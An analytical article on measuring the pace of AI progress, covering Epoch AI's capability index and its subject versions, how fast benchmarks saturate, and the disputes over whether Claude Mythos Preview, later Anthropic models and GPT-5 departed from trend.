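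The gap is also an average over models, but a trend depends on how the gap changes over time. If the gap had grown steadily from zero to 0.24 units over a year and a half, its average would still be about 0.12, but progress on the reported benchmarks would have been 0.16 units a year faster. That is almost a quarter of the slope that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024.

Published scores are only a rough guide to which benchmarks companies trained for. If even one of the eight companies reports a score on a benchmark, that benchmark is classed as "optimized-for" for every model, including models from the other seven. Customers expect to see scores on standard tests, so a company can report them without having prepared for the tests. A company can also train on tasks similar to those in a test and never mention the test.

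Training for a whole subject would be especially hard to detect this way. The unreported group in the full list includes GSO-Bench, which tests whether models can make software run faster, and CadEval, which tests whether they can produce computer-aided designs. If companies trained heavily on code in general, scores on both would probably rise along with those on SWE-bench Verified, and the gap between the two groups would stay small. A small gap therefore doesn't show that progress is equally fast in subjects without automatic checking.

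### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for single subjects. For mathematics and software engineering, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only that subject's benchmarks. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

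Reusing each benchmark's difficulty and slope is one reason why these indices can't show which subject has progressed faster. Suppose that mathematical ability M is always twice general ability G. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 8 and a slope of 1, a model's score is:

σ(M − 8) = σ(2G − 8) = σ(2(G − 4))

The general index uses only the right-hand side, so it gives the benchmark a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 2. Calculating capability from the mathematics score with those values gives G, so the mathematics index rises exactly as fast as the general one, although mathematical ability is rising twice as fast. Giving the two anchor models the same scores in every index would remove any remaining difference in overall pace.

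A sudden change is easier to see, because no fixed difficulty and slope can match the scores both before and after it. The indices can also show that a model or model family is unusually strong in one subject. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their general ECI would suggest. The gap in mathematics may be narrowing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both have a Math-ECI within a point of their general ECI.

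The choice of subject can also decide which models count as record-setters. According to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page of findings by the researcher who leads its ECI work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the general index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record on the Math-ECI with 170, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Astra would therefore be part of a frontier envelope for mathematics but not one for software. The 6-point gap between Astra's two subject scores equals about five months of progress at the general index's recent pace.

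#### A jump in cybersecurity

Epoch AI finds that the frontier of the general ECI has risen in a straight line since September 2024. It doesn't appear to have published a search for breakpoints in the mathematics and software versions of the index. Its cybersecurity index shows the clearest departure from a straight line in a single subject.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software weakness. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

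Both intervals exclude zero, which is fairly good evidence of a jump. It is weaker evidence of a bend, which would require later models to keep improving at a faster rate. Claude Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity benchmarks, but it was released in June, just two months after Mythos Preview, which is too soon to say much about the slope.

The size of the jump depends on the version of Mythos Preview and the mix of benchmarks. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5. Even the stronger April version is hard to tell apart from GPT-5.5 on older benchmarks, which both models nearly saturate. Much of its lead comes from large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, a set of simulated networks built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and a test of stealing from smart contracts.

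Epoch AI also had to decide what counts as a perfect score on ExploitGym. The benchmark contains 898 weaknesses, but its makers estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow a complete attack, so Epoch treated 65% as the maximum. Epoch says any maximum of 50% or more gives similar results.

How the benchmarks are divided may matter more. Epoch AI counts 34 added cybersecurity benchmarks, while the list has about fifteen. The two figures match if each difficulty tier and each of OpenAI's 15 simulated networks counts as a separate benchmark. OpenAI's networks would then make up 44% of the entries. OpenAI reports those results only for its own models, so they could strongly affect GPT-5.5's position but would not directly affect Mythos Preview's.

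Cybersecurity itself combines different skills, including finding weaknesses and exploiting them. Epoch AI knows of no public, unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code. Serious weaknesses recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Anthropic giving selected companies access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits, so it could reflect more searching as well as a better model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, found that Mythos Preview turned up one minor weakness and four false alarms. Epoch concludes that the model was a clear advance at exploiting weaknesses, but that it is uncertain how much better it was at finding them.

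The general ECI could hardly have shown any of this, because it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. If three of its 59 benchmarks tested cybersecurity and all 59 counted equally, a model that scored 10 points higher on only those three would gain about half a point on the index.

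## Whether benchmarks really saturate faster and faster

Another way to judge the pace of AI progress, without a composite index, is to measure how long benchmarks last before models saturate them. If new tests once stayed useful for decades and now last a year or two, progress seems to be speeding up. But the average lifetime also depends on which benchmarks analysts count, what score they treat as saturation, and how they handle benchmarks that models haven't saturated yet.

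### The chart behind the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which says that models used to take decades to surpass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, but by then routinely did so within a few years. The paper charts this trend to argue for the Dynabench website, where people keep adding questions that fool the latest models, so that the tests get harder as the models improve.

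Each benchmark has its own line on the chart. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update by Kiela and three others, gives the formula:

scaled score = (model's score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches the human score. If the starting score is 70 and people score 90, a model that scores 85 is at −0.25.

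| Version | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 2021 chart | MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (speech), ImageNet (photographs), SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 (reading), GLUE (language understanding) |
| Added in 2023 | SuperGLUE (a harder GLUE), HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* shows all 12 benchmarks on one chart. As of late 2026, its data ended in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and the tests built for them.

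When Contextual AI updated the chart, it found that by 2023 the newer lines were slightly less steep, because researchers had responded to GLUE and SuperGLUE by making much harder tests and had begun to test models with few or no worked examples. On BIG-Bench Hard, models were still well behind people.

#### Where human level was set

The date on which a line reaches zero depends on the human score. SuperGLUE came out in May 2019 with a human score of 89.8, and Microsoft's DeBERTa later passed it with 90.3, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). If the human score had been one point higher, DeBERTa would have fallen short. Both scores are averages over several tasks, and according to the report, AI had not overtaken people on every one of them.

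*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines comparisons between AI systems and people in natural language understanding. It finds problems with the test data, scoring and methods that favour AI systems or make the comparison unfair. It concludes that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but also none that people were still better. Another objection is about what the tests measure. After *Nature* printed a similar graph, the essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, named after *Nature*'s headline, replied that the headline's claim was based only on results from particular benchmarks.

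These are good reasons to doubt that AI had matched people at reading or reasoning in general, but weaker reasons to doubt that newer benchmarks saturate faster. Underestimating human performance makes every benchmark appear to saturate sooner than it did, but it creates a false trend only if the error is larger for newer benchmarks.

#### One old benchmark makes most of the trend

A blog post by Ghosh gives approximate lifetimes, measured from a benchmark's release until models reached human level. Here they are in order of release:

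| Benchmark | Lifetime in years |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 |
| ImageNet | 3 |
| SQuAD | 2 |
| GLUE | 1.2 |
| SuperGLUE | 1.6 |
| MMLU | 4 |
| GSM8K | 2 |
| GPQA | 1 |

The first four benchmarks lasted 5.1 years on average and the last four 2.2 years. Without MNIST, the first group's average drops to 2.1 years, and the trend disappears.

ImageNet's lifetime is also debatable. Ghosh says models overtook people on it around 2015, so a lifetime of three years implies a start in about 2012, but the dataset came out in 2009. Changing this one start date to 2009 makes the lifetime six years, which raises the older group's average, still without MNIST, to 3.1 years and brings the trend back.

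SuperGLUE also lasted longer than GLUE on these figures, although Contextual AI says it saturated even faster. Contextual AI may have meant the time models took to get close to the human score.

Models have already reached human level on all eight benchmarks on the list. Ghosh mentions newer ones, such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but they have no lifetime to put in the table. People who compile such lists also tend to pick famous tests, and a test that models never improved on is less likely to become famous.

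Annual reports select benchmarks too. Stanford HAI analysed some 50 benchmarks for its yearly AI Index and used just over 20, according to its interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*. It left some out because they showed minimal progress. That can happen when scores are already high, as in the institute's main example, ImageNet, where the best score was already 91% and rose by only 0.1 points in a year. But readers who see only the benchmarks where scores improved can't tell how many others showed little progress, or why.

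### Thousands of benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) avoided bias toward famous benchmarks by covering 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. The scores came from Papers With Code, a website that gathered results from research papers. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

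They then looked at how the record score on each benchmark changed over time. They kept only records with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. A clustering program sorted the curves by shape:

- 460 curves (43%) rose steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then flattened.
- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

Ott and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of benchmarks quickly approach saturation or stagnation, especially in recent years. Their sorting of benchmarks by the shape of their progress curves supports the general claim better than the claim about recent years. Before clustering, they rescaled every curve to run from its lowest score to its highest, so a benchmark whose record stopped at 60% looks the same as one whose record stopped at 99%. They acknowledge that a flat curve can mean that models reached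 the ceiling, that the technology stopped improving or that researchers lost interest. They also resampled the curves to a common length, so a benchmark that flattened after six months can look like one that flattened after five years.

Missing data could also produce flat curves. To check the coverage of Papers With Code, Ott and colleagues sampled papers that cited 20 of the datasets. They estimated that 291 papers had set records on those datasets. The website included 95 of them, about a third. If the missing records were mostly late ones, results on some benchmarks only seem to have stopped improving.

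The 241 late jumps show that scores on a benchmark can rise again after a flat stretch. In each case, someone who looked during the flat stretch could have concluded that progress was over.

### Why recent benchmarks look short-lived

Even a complete list of benchmarks can make lifetimes seem to be getting shorter when they aren't. Suppose researchers launch three benchmarks at the start of every year, and models always saturate the first after one year, the second after three and the third after six. At the end of 2026, an analyst averages the lifetimes of all the benchmarks saturated so far.

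| Launch | Lifetimes the analyst can see | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 or earlier | 1, 3 and 6 years | 3.3 years |
| 2022 to 2024 | 1 and 3 years | 2 years |
| 2025 and 2026 | 1 year | 1 year |

The average lifetime seems to have fallen by more than two thirds, although actual lifetimes haven't changed. A benchmark released in 2025 can't have lasted six years by the end of 2026, so the only recent benchmarks with known lifetimes are those that saturated quickly. Statisticians call the others censored, because the analyst knows how long they have lasted so far but not how long they will last in total.

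Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, corrects this by keeping the censored cases in the count. At each age, it takes all the benchmarks that have been around that long without saturating before then, and asks what share of them saturate at that age. These are the results for the 18 benchmarks from 2021 to 2026 in the example:

| Age | Benchmarks still in the count | Saturate at this age | Share unsaturated afterwards |
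|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 | 6 | 67% |
| 3 years | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 6 years | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Only the benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 are at least three years old. Eight of them, two from each year, are still unsaturated just before three years. Half of those eight saturate at three years, so the unsaturated share falls from 67% to 33%.

The analyst calculates the average lifetime by multiplying the length of each period by the share of benchmarks still unsaturated during it, then adding the results. This gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.67 + 3 × 0.33, or about 3.3 years, which is correct. Averaging only the 11 benchmarks that have saturated gives 2.2 years.

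Comparing old and new benchmarks at the same age shows whether lifetimes are getting shorter. In the example, a third of the benchmarks saturate within a year, whether they date from 2021 or 2026. If the share had risen to two thirds for the 2026 benchmarks, the comparison would show the rise by the time they were a year old.

Survival analysis requires the analyst to choose benchmarks without knowing whether or when they saturated, for example by taking every test from a certain conference in a certain year. It also requires that if people stop testing models on a benchmark, their reason has nothing to do with how close it was to saturation. Nobody appears to have published a survival analysis of AI benchmarks.

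### What counts as saturated

A benchmark's measured lifetime also depends on how the analyst defines saturation. While checking the capability scale behind a price index for AI, Zhu judged whether each of 64 benchmarks was saturated by the share of leading models that scored within a given margin of its ceiling. One benchmark was saturated with a margin of 2 percentage points, three with 5 points, and six, still fewer than one in ten, with 10 points.

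Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, got 29 out of 60. They studied a different set of benchmarks, all text-based, but their definition is also very different. They call a benchmark saturated when its top five models score too close together to tell apart, and they measure this with an index:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference

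The index is close to 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with the noise, and Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation. The noise depends on the number of questions. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of that number, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20.

That adjustment can determine the result. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the saturation index is 0.84 with the adjustment and 0.03 with all 400 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but more than four-fifths of them moved to a different saturation band, out of five. The ranking is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the count of 29 depends heavily on the adjustment and would be lower without it.

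Their index also uses the best score so far to estimate the ceiling. If five models all score 30% on a hard test, the test can count as saturated, even though a better model could later score higher. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

The score chosen to count as saturation affects some benchmarks' lifetimes more than others'. By the ECI's equation, going from 90% to 98% takes about 8 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 21 on one as shallow as WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about seven months and 18 months, respectively. A stricter definition of saturation would therefore lengthen the lifetimes of shallow benchmarks most. If newer benchmarks are steeper, as Lewis's calculation suggests, the stricter definition would add more time to older benchmarks and make lifetimes seem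 to shrink more.

#### What age reveals

Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference isn't statistically significant. It is also surprisingly small, because if 43% of benchmarks saturated in about their first year and the rest kept saturating at the same rate, about 94% would be saturated after five years.

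One explanation is that new benchmarks do saturate faster than old ones did. Another is that many saturated old benchmarks never made it into the sample. Akhtar and colleagues required reasonably current results for every benchmark, and they took a benchmark from AI companies' reports only if it appeared in at least five of them. People tend to stop using a test once it can't separate the best models, so the old benchmarks still in use may be unusually slow to saturate. Telling these explanations apart would require records of the same benchmarks over time, including abandoned ones, rather than a single snapshot.

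Larger benchmarks may last longer. In the snapshot, they were less saturated, partly because they can detect smaller differences between models. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

### Benchmark makers aim at a moving target

Lifetimes would be an unreliable measure of AI progress even if analysts had perfect data and agreed on a definition, because the makers of a benchmark decide how hard it is. The ECI's equation shows how much this matters:

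lifetime = (D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α − C₀) / v

D and α are again the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and p is the score that counts as saturation. C₀ is the capability of the best model at launch, and v is how much the frontier rises each year.

If a benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and counts as saturated at a score of 95%, a model has to be 14 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty to saturate it. The table shows such a benchmark's lifetime at the frontier's pace before and after April 2024.

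| Difficulty at launch | 8 points a year | 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points above the best model | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 points above the best model | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

When benchmarks start equally far ahead of the models, nearly doubling the pace of progress almost halves their lifetimes. But the harder benchmark lasts about as long in the fast period as the easier one does in the slow period. If benchmark makers respond to faster progress by writing harder benchmarks, lifetimes can stay the same while AI progress speeds up.

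Benchmark makers have done this at least since researchers replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, so the lack of a clear trend after MNIST is poor evidence that progress has been steady. Likewise, a run of short benchmark lifetimes could just mean that several teams misjudged how hard their tests were.

### The record since 2024

A recent example of fast saturation is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launch.

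The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. A model would have lost the point for a right answer wherever the original answer was wrong, so the correction could account for part of the rise, but it can't account for most of it. If the 43 problems all come from the original 50, Astra would have solved about 84% of the original set even if it had failed every problem Epoch removed.

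ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles from 2019, lasted much longer. Akhtar and colleagues listed it among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. In 2026, its organiser, ARC Prize, verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than six years after the puzzles came out. Models therefore saturated both a very short-lived benchmark and a very long-lived one in 2026.

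ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, over five years after the first version, and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. The shorter gap fits the claim that benchmarks are saturating faster. However, the gap depends on when the organisers choose to publish a new test, which they can do before models have saturated the old one.

SWE-bench Verified shows that a benchmark can stop being useful before models have mastered it. OpenAI released this set of 500 software bugs in August 2024 and advised against using it 18 months later. In its audit of 138 problems that models often failed, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that fixed every bug properly, without guessing what the flawed tests required, might therefore score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems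 during training, which could raise their scores.

Akhtar and colleagues use this case to show that a plateau can come from faults in a test instead of a limit on what models can do. Counting the 18 months as a time to saturation would make benchmarks seem to saturate faster than they do. Treating SWE-bench Verified as censored would be better, but it breaks the second condition of survival analysis, because OpenAI looked for faults in the problems that were keeping scores from rising.

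Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from early 2025, is still in use. The University of Sydney (2026) reports early scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1. These scores were low partly because of how the exam's makers filtered the questions. In September 2026, after about 20 months, the best scores were still well below the ceiling. The exam has already lasted longer than FrontierMath Tier 4, GLUE and GPQA did, but a list of benchmarks that have already saturated would leave it out.

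There are too few recent cases to show whether benchmark lifetimes are still getting shorter or have started to lengthen. There is stronger evidence that benchmarks saturate faster than they once did. MNIST lasted about 14 years, while few prominent tests since GLUE have lasted more than four. This difference partly reflects how many people were trying to solve the benchmarks, because the number of language and vision benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' data began to rise only in 2013.

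The difficulty of the benchmarks that models saturate is better evidence of progress than the time they take to saturate them. GLUE and FrontierMath Tier 4 both took about 14 months, although GLUE tests ordinary language understanding and Tier 4 consists of mathematics problems that challenge specialists. The threshold for saturation was also higher on Tier 4, at nearly 100% compared with an average human score on GLUE.

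## When rival measures disagreed about the same months

In April and May 2026, analysts variously described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a sharp break from the trend, as roughly on trend, and as too capable for existing tests to measure. People had disagreed similarly about GPT-5 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra raised the same kind of question in September 2026. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the models compared, the period covered and the version of the scale used.

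### Claude Mythos Preview

| Measure | Models compared | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal version of the ECI | Anthropic's own record-setters | About 6 points above trend |
| The same scores converted to the public ECI scale | Leading models from all developers | Close to trend |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Leading models from all developers | At least 16 hours |

#### One jump, several slope ratios

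Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the company's own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Anthropic merged its internal test results with Epoch's public data and fitted the ECI's equation to the combined data, so that all the models are on one scale. Few models and tests appear in both datasets, so the link between them is weak, and Anthropic warns that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

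To look for a change of pace, Anthropic kept only those of its own models that had set a record when they came out, each at its best setting. It fitted two joined lines to their scores, with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. An outside analysis posted on a forum gives the slopes behind the two extremes, in AECI points a year:

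| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Most of the difference comes from dividing one jump by two lengths of time. If a single new model is above the old trend line, and the steeper line starts at the breakpoint, then:

slope ratio = 1 + points above the old line / (old slope × years since the breakpoint)

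In its card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old trend line that rose by 13.6 points a year. The formula gives a ratio of 3.6 if the breakpoint is Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, and 2.2 if it is Opus 4.5, more than four months before. A breakpoint a full year before Mythos Preview would give 1.4. The same 5.8-point gap can therefore produce very different ratios, depending on the breakpoint. These ratios don't match Anthropic's exactly, partly because its scores and its estimate of the old slope changed between the two cards.

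The date assigned to Mythos Preview matters as much as the breakpoint. Anthropic staff could use an early version starting on 24 February, 19 days after Opus 4.6 was released. Dating the model to that day instead of 7 April would raise the ratio from 3.6 to about 11. The comparison would be unfair, since staff presumably had Opus 4.6 before its release too, but it shows how little a slope means when it depends on two models released close together.

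The lead in months is a more robust figure. At 13.6 points a year, a lead of 5.8 points is about five months of progress. The forum analysis, which used scores read off Anthropic's chart, found a similar lead of roughly four months. It put Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, a gain of 8 points in two months that would previously have taken about six.

Even this smaller claim depends on the benchmarks, and few of them are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic used the tests its teams regularly track, and acknowledges that this has a selection effect. A company is likely to track tests of the skills it is working on, so its index could rise faster than an outsider's. Anthropic also refitted the index as it would have stood at each past release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This is a good check on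 a result that depends on one new model, but Anthropic doesn't report what it found.

#### Faster progress and its cause

Anthropic was interested in the slope ratio because of its safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI speeding up research so much that two years of progress fit into one. A ratio above 2 could mean that Anthropic's models had crossed it, but only if AI had caused the acceleration. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't, for four reasons:

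- The staff behind the advances said that they had made them without much help from AI.
- A rise up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so overall progress speeds up by much less.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

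Outsiders can't check the first reason, because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret, but they can dispute the third. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. The forum analysis cites another estimate, that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. The estimates rest on very different assumptions about how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. The AECI can't show which is right, because it measures only how fast scores rise.

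#### Why the same model looked ordinary on the public scale

The technology writer Ramez Naam published a chart that put Mythos Preview close to the public ECI's trend. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited the chart as evidence that the model was not far off trend on a measure broader than METR's. The chart looked like an independent result that contradicted Anthropic's.

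Naam's chart wasn't independent of Anthropic's data. Epoch hadn't published an official score for Mythos Preview, and a reply to the writer Todd's newsletter pointed out that the chart, too, used Anthropic's AECI scores, converted to the public scale. The conversion also adds some error. The forum analysis found that the chart's score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match the public one.

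The more important difference is which models each chart included. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while Naam compared it with the leading models from every developer. If one company's best models are usually 5 points behind the industry's record and a new release closes the gap, the company's trend line bends sharply upwards while the industry's doesn't change. Both charts can be correct, but Anthropic's is better for judging whether something had changed inside the company, and Naam's for judging whether the world's best AI had arrived early.

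Anthropic's line also switches between kinds of model. The models that set its recent records before April 2026 were Opus models, and leaked material described Mythos Preview as part of a new, larger tier. A larger model can raise the record once without making later models improve faster. A trend line through the Opus models alone would have shown no break that spring, because Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old line.

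Differences in the subjects tested may have widened the gap between the public ECI and Anthropic's AECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch's cybersecurity index, but the public ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks contain more of them, the AECI would reflect a strength that the public index mostly doesn't measure. Anthropic doesn't publish the list of those benchmarks, so this is a guess.

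#### Why METR couldn't settle the matter

METR's estimate of at least 16 hours fits all of these accounts. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days, as METR estimates they have since 2024, a model released in early April would have a horizon of about 19 hours. If they doubled every 131 days, the slower pace since 2023, its horizon would be about 17 hours.

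The forum analysis converted Anthropic's jump into a horizon of 87 hours. It multiplied the two months between releases by the slope ratio of 4.28 to get 8.6 months of progress, then assumed that the horizon doubles every three months. Other conversions of the same jump give much shorter horizons. Using the six months of progress that the analysis read off the chart gives 48 hours, and using Epoch's rule of thumb that 5 ECI points match one doubling gives about 36. METR had too few long tasks to distinguish 17 hours from 36 or 87, so its measurement could not show whether the model was far above trend.

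The analysis also included a scenario in which horizons kept doubling every month and, by the end of 2026, AI models could do tasks that take a person more than five years. Its author didn't consider this likely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. That caution was justified, because the calculation treats a single jump as a new growth rate.

Marcus objected to METR's chart for other reasons. It covers only software tasks, and a 50% success rate is a low standard for anyone who needs reliable work. He added that METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure models at 80% or 95% success. The 80% horizon could therefore be a useful test. These horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of around three hours, and METR has many more tasks of that length. However, the 80% horizon depends more on the shape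 of the fitted curve, so it wouldn't give a clear answer either.

Several people tried to get around the limit by predicting METR's result from the AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post on the statistics blog abstatisticalconsulting, took the scores from a chart because Anthropic had shared them only in that form. Such a prediction can estimate what METR would have found with longer tasks, but it can't confirm the AECI's result because it is based on the same scores.

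#### What the later models showed

One new model's result isn't enough to tell a one-off jump from a faster trend. After a jump, later models follow a higher line parallel to the old one, whereas after a change of slope, their results rise further and further above the old line. Anthropic continued to address the question in its later cards for seven months.

| Model | Benchmarks behind its score | Position on the AECI |
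|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 25 | On the old trend |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | Between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, on the old trend |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 67 | 161.3, above the old trend |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 40 | 162.1, above the old trend |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | – | Part of a steeper trend |

Until the summer, the results looked more like a single jump. Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and couldn't affect the slope ratio. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, but Anthropic didn't interpret it as a further change of slope. If the old line continued at 13.6 points a year from April, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, Mythos 5 roughly 4 and Opus 5 roughly 3, so the lead was shrinking. This comparison is rough because it uses a score read off a chart and mixes scores from different editions of the index.

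The editions differ because Anthropic refits the whole index for each card and the set of tests changes. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, abstatisticalconsulting found that all the values on the chart had shifted slightly when Anthropic switched from 25 evaluations to 11, and had to recalculate the index's relationship with time horizons. Anthropic says, correctly, that such shifts are well within its error bars, but the error bars are wide. Opus 5's 95% interval runs from 158.0 to 167.3, a range equal to more than eight months of progress at the old pace. Like the error bars for Mythos Preview, it comes from refits on 80% of the benchmarks, so a new set of benchmarks could move the score further.

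Which models count as record-setters is also a matter of judgement. Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had measured, by 0.8 points, but Anthropic reasonably left it out of the slope calculation because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Including it would probably have made the new trend look slightly shallower, since a gain of 0.8 points in about six weeks is only half the old pace.

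Anthropic changed its reading of the AECI scores when it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the model's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic writes that a change of slope now fits the scores better than the one-time jump it had reported before. Progress was 1.88 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28). Judging by thezvi's reading of the chart, Mythos 5.2 scored almost 5 points higher than Mythos 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. That is a pace of about 25 points a year, nearly twice the old one.

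This is better evidence than Anthropic had in April, because it covers several models and a longer period. The new ratio is also close to the bottom of April's range, so the forum analysis was only partly right to warn that the boost was temporary. Growth fell below 67 points a year, but part of the boost lasted.

The ratio of 1.88 caused a new dispute because it was close to 2, the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Progress was at least twice as fast in 32 of 100 refits, so thezvi argues that Anthropic can't rule out having crossed the threshold. The true chance could be higher than 32% if the refits again kept 80% of the benchmarks. But thezvi also thinks the official error bars on AECI scores exaggerate the real error. If that is right, the ratio is more securely below 2, which weakens thezvi's argument from the refits. As in April, the ratio doesn't measure how much of the acceleration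 AI caused. For that, thezvi relies on a separate METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by about 1.9 times.

### GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people thought it was only a small step forward. Ho and colleagues' capability scores seem to contradict this. The scores rose by about 1.0 units from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but only 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizons, a gain of 0.6 units makes the horizon about nine times as long, and 1.0 makes it about 40 times as long.

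Capability also rose faster from GPT-4 to GPT-5, at about 0.41 units a year over 29 months, compared with about 0.22 units a year over about 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

But the people who were disappointed had already used the models in between. These are some of the records in Epoch's tables:

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
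| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 5.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |

The scores come from two editions of the index, so the smaller gains are approximate. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, but only about 3 points above o3. It raised the record by even less, because OpenAI's o3-pro had already beaten o3. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the record would have risen by more than 4 points between o3 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 was slightly below trend. METR's original figures also show a modest gain, from a little under two hours for o3 to a little over two hours for GPT-5.

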